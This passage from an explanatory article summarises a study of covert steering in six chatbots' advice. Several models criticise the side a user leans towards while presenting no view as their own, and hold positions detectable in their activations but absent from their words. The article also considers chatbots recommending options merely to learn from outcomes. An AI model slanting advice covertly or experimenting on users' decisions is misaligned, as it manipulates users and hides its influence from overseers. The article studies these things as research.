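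- advise a user who leans towards one side and has to make the decision personally.

Each request came in two versions, one for each side. Two AI judges scored the replies from −4 to +4, where a positive score favours the model's own position. The average of the two versions' scores is the model's *own influence*, and half the difference between them is the *ask influence*, which measures how far the reply follows the user. For example, Grok 4.6 rejected large-scale cancellation of student debt whichever way the user leaned. Both replies scored +4, so its own influence was 4 and its ask influence was 0. A model that argued at full strength for whatever each user already thought would have an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4.

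All six models wrote a strong case for either side when asked for an argument, and their own positions barely showed. They differed from one another when the user wanted help thinking. The table shows the results for public policy, except the last column, which covers all topics.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict | Critical replies that state a view as the model's own |
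|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

Three of the models mostly built on what the user already thought. Sonnet and Muse rarely reached a conclusion, and Grok leaned towards its own answer. The models pushed their own positions most on moral questions and least on public policy.

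The slant appeared in what the replies criticised. When the user leaned against the model's position, 46% of replies criticised the user's side without similarly criticising the other, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. Across both groups, 85% of these one-sided replies did not present any view as the model's own.

Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, though some of it is easy to see. When Grok opens its reply with "No", the user can see that it disagrees, even if Grok never calls this an opinion. Sonnet's steering can be harder to notice. It offered to test the views of users on both sides of a question about code storage, then favoured the same option in both replies.

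A slant does not always make advice bad. In one of the dilemmas, an executive could secretly read a competitor's confidential plans. A model that argued as well for reading them as against it would not obviously be a better adviser. Telling users about a slant might not protect them much. The paper cites an experiment in which warning people that a chatbot flattered its users changed their opinion of it without reliably reducing its influence.

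In the three models with public weights, the researchers also trained a simple statistical test on the network's internal activity to detect whether the model's own position agreed with the user's. On public policy, Ministral's replies followed the user almost completely, but the test was still right 88% of the time, against 53% for a baseline. When the researchers pushed the activity in the opposite direction, Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76, so its replies favoured the other side. An equally strong push in a random direction did not have this effect. Ministral's replies also switched sides, but about half of them were garbled at full strength. A weaker push moved them the same way and left nearly all of them readable.

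This is good evidence that something can shape a chatbot's advice without appearing in its words, but it is a limited guide to ordinary use. Each type of request had a single English template, every user stated a preference, and the conversations stopped after one reply. AI judges did all the scoring, and nobody measured whether the advice changed what people decided.

### Recommendations made for the sake of the data

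Pradhan and colleagues found steering towards a position the model already has, whereas exploration steers users towards options the system is uncertain about. Comparing two users with opposite views reveals a consistent slant, but both this comparison and the audits that Velez and colleagues suggest could easily miss occasional exploration.

Suppose one of the six models had recommended the less promising option 2% of the time to learn from the results. The six replies to a given question, three for each side, would have an 11% chance of including at least one such recommendation. Over all 220 questions, about 26 of 1,320 replies would be exploratory, too few to change the averages noticeably, so the study would report nothing unusual.

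There is evidence from real conversations that chatbots ask questions, and from tests that they slant advice. The DeepMind work shows that a method of varying answers to learn from people's choices succeeds when those choices are simulated. None of these studies observed a deployed chatbot recommending a consequential choice because of what it would learn from the outcome, and none could rule it out. An outsider could not settle the matter from the replies alone, and would need the operator's records of what the training rewarded and whether the results of people's decisions ever came back to the system.
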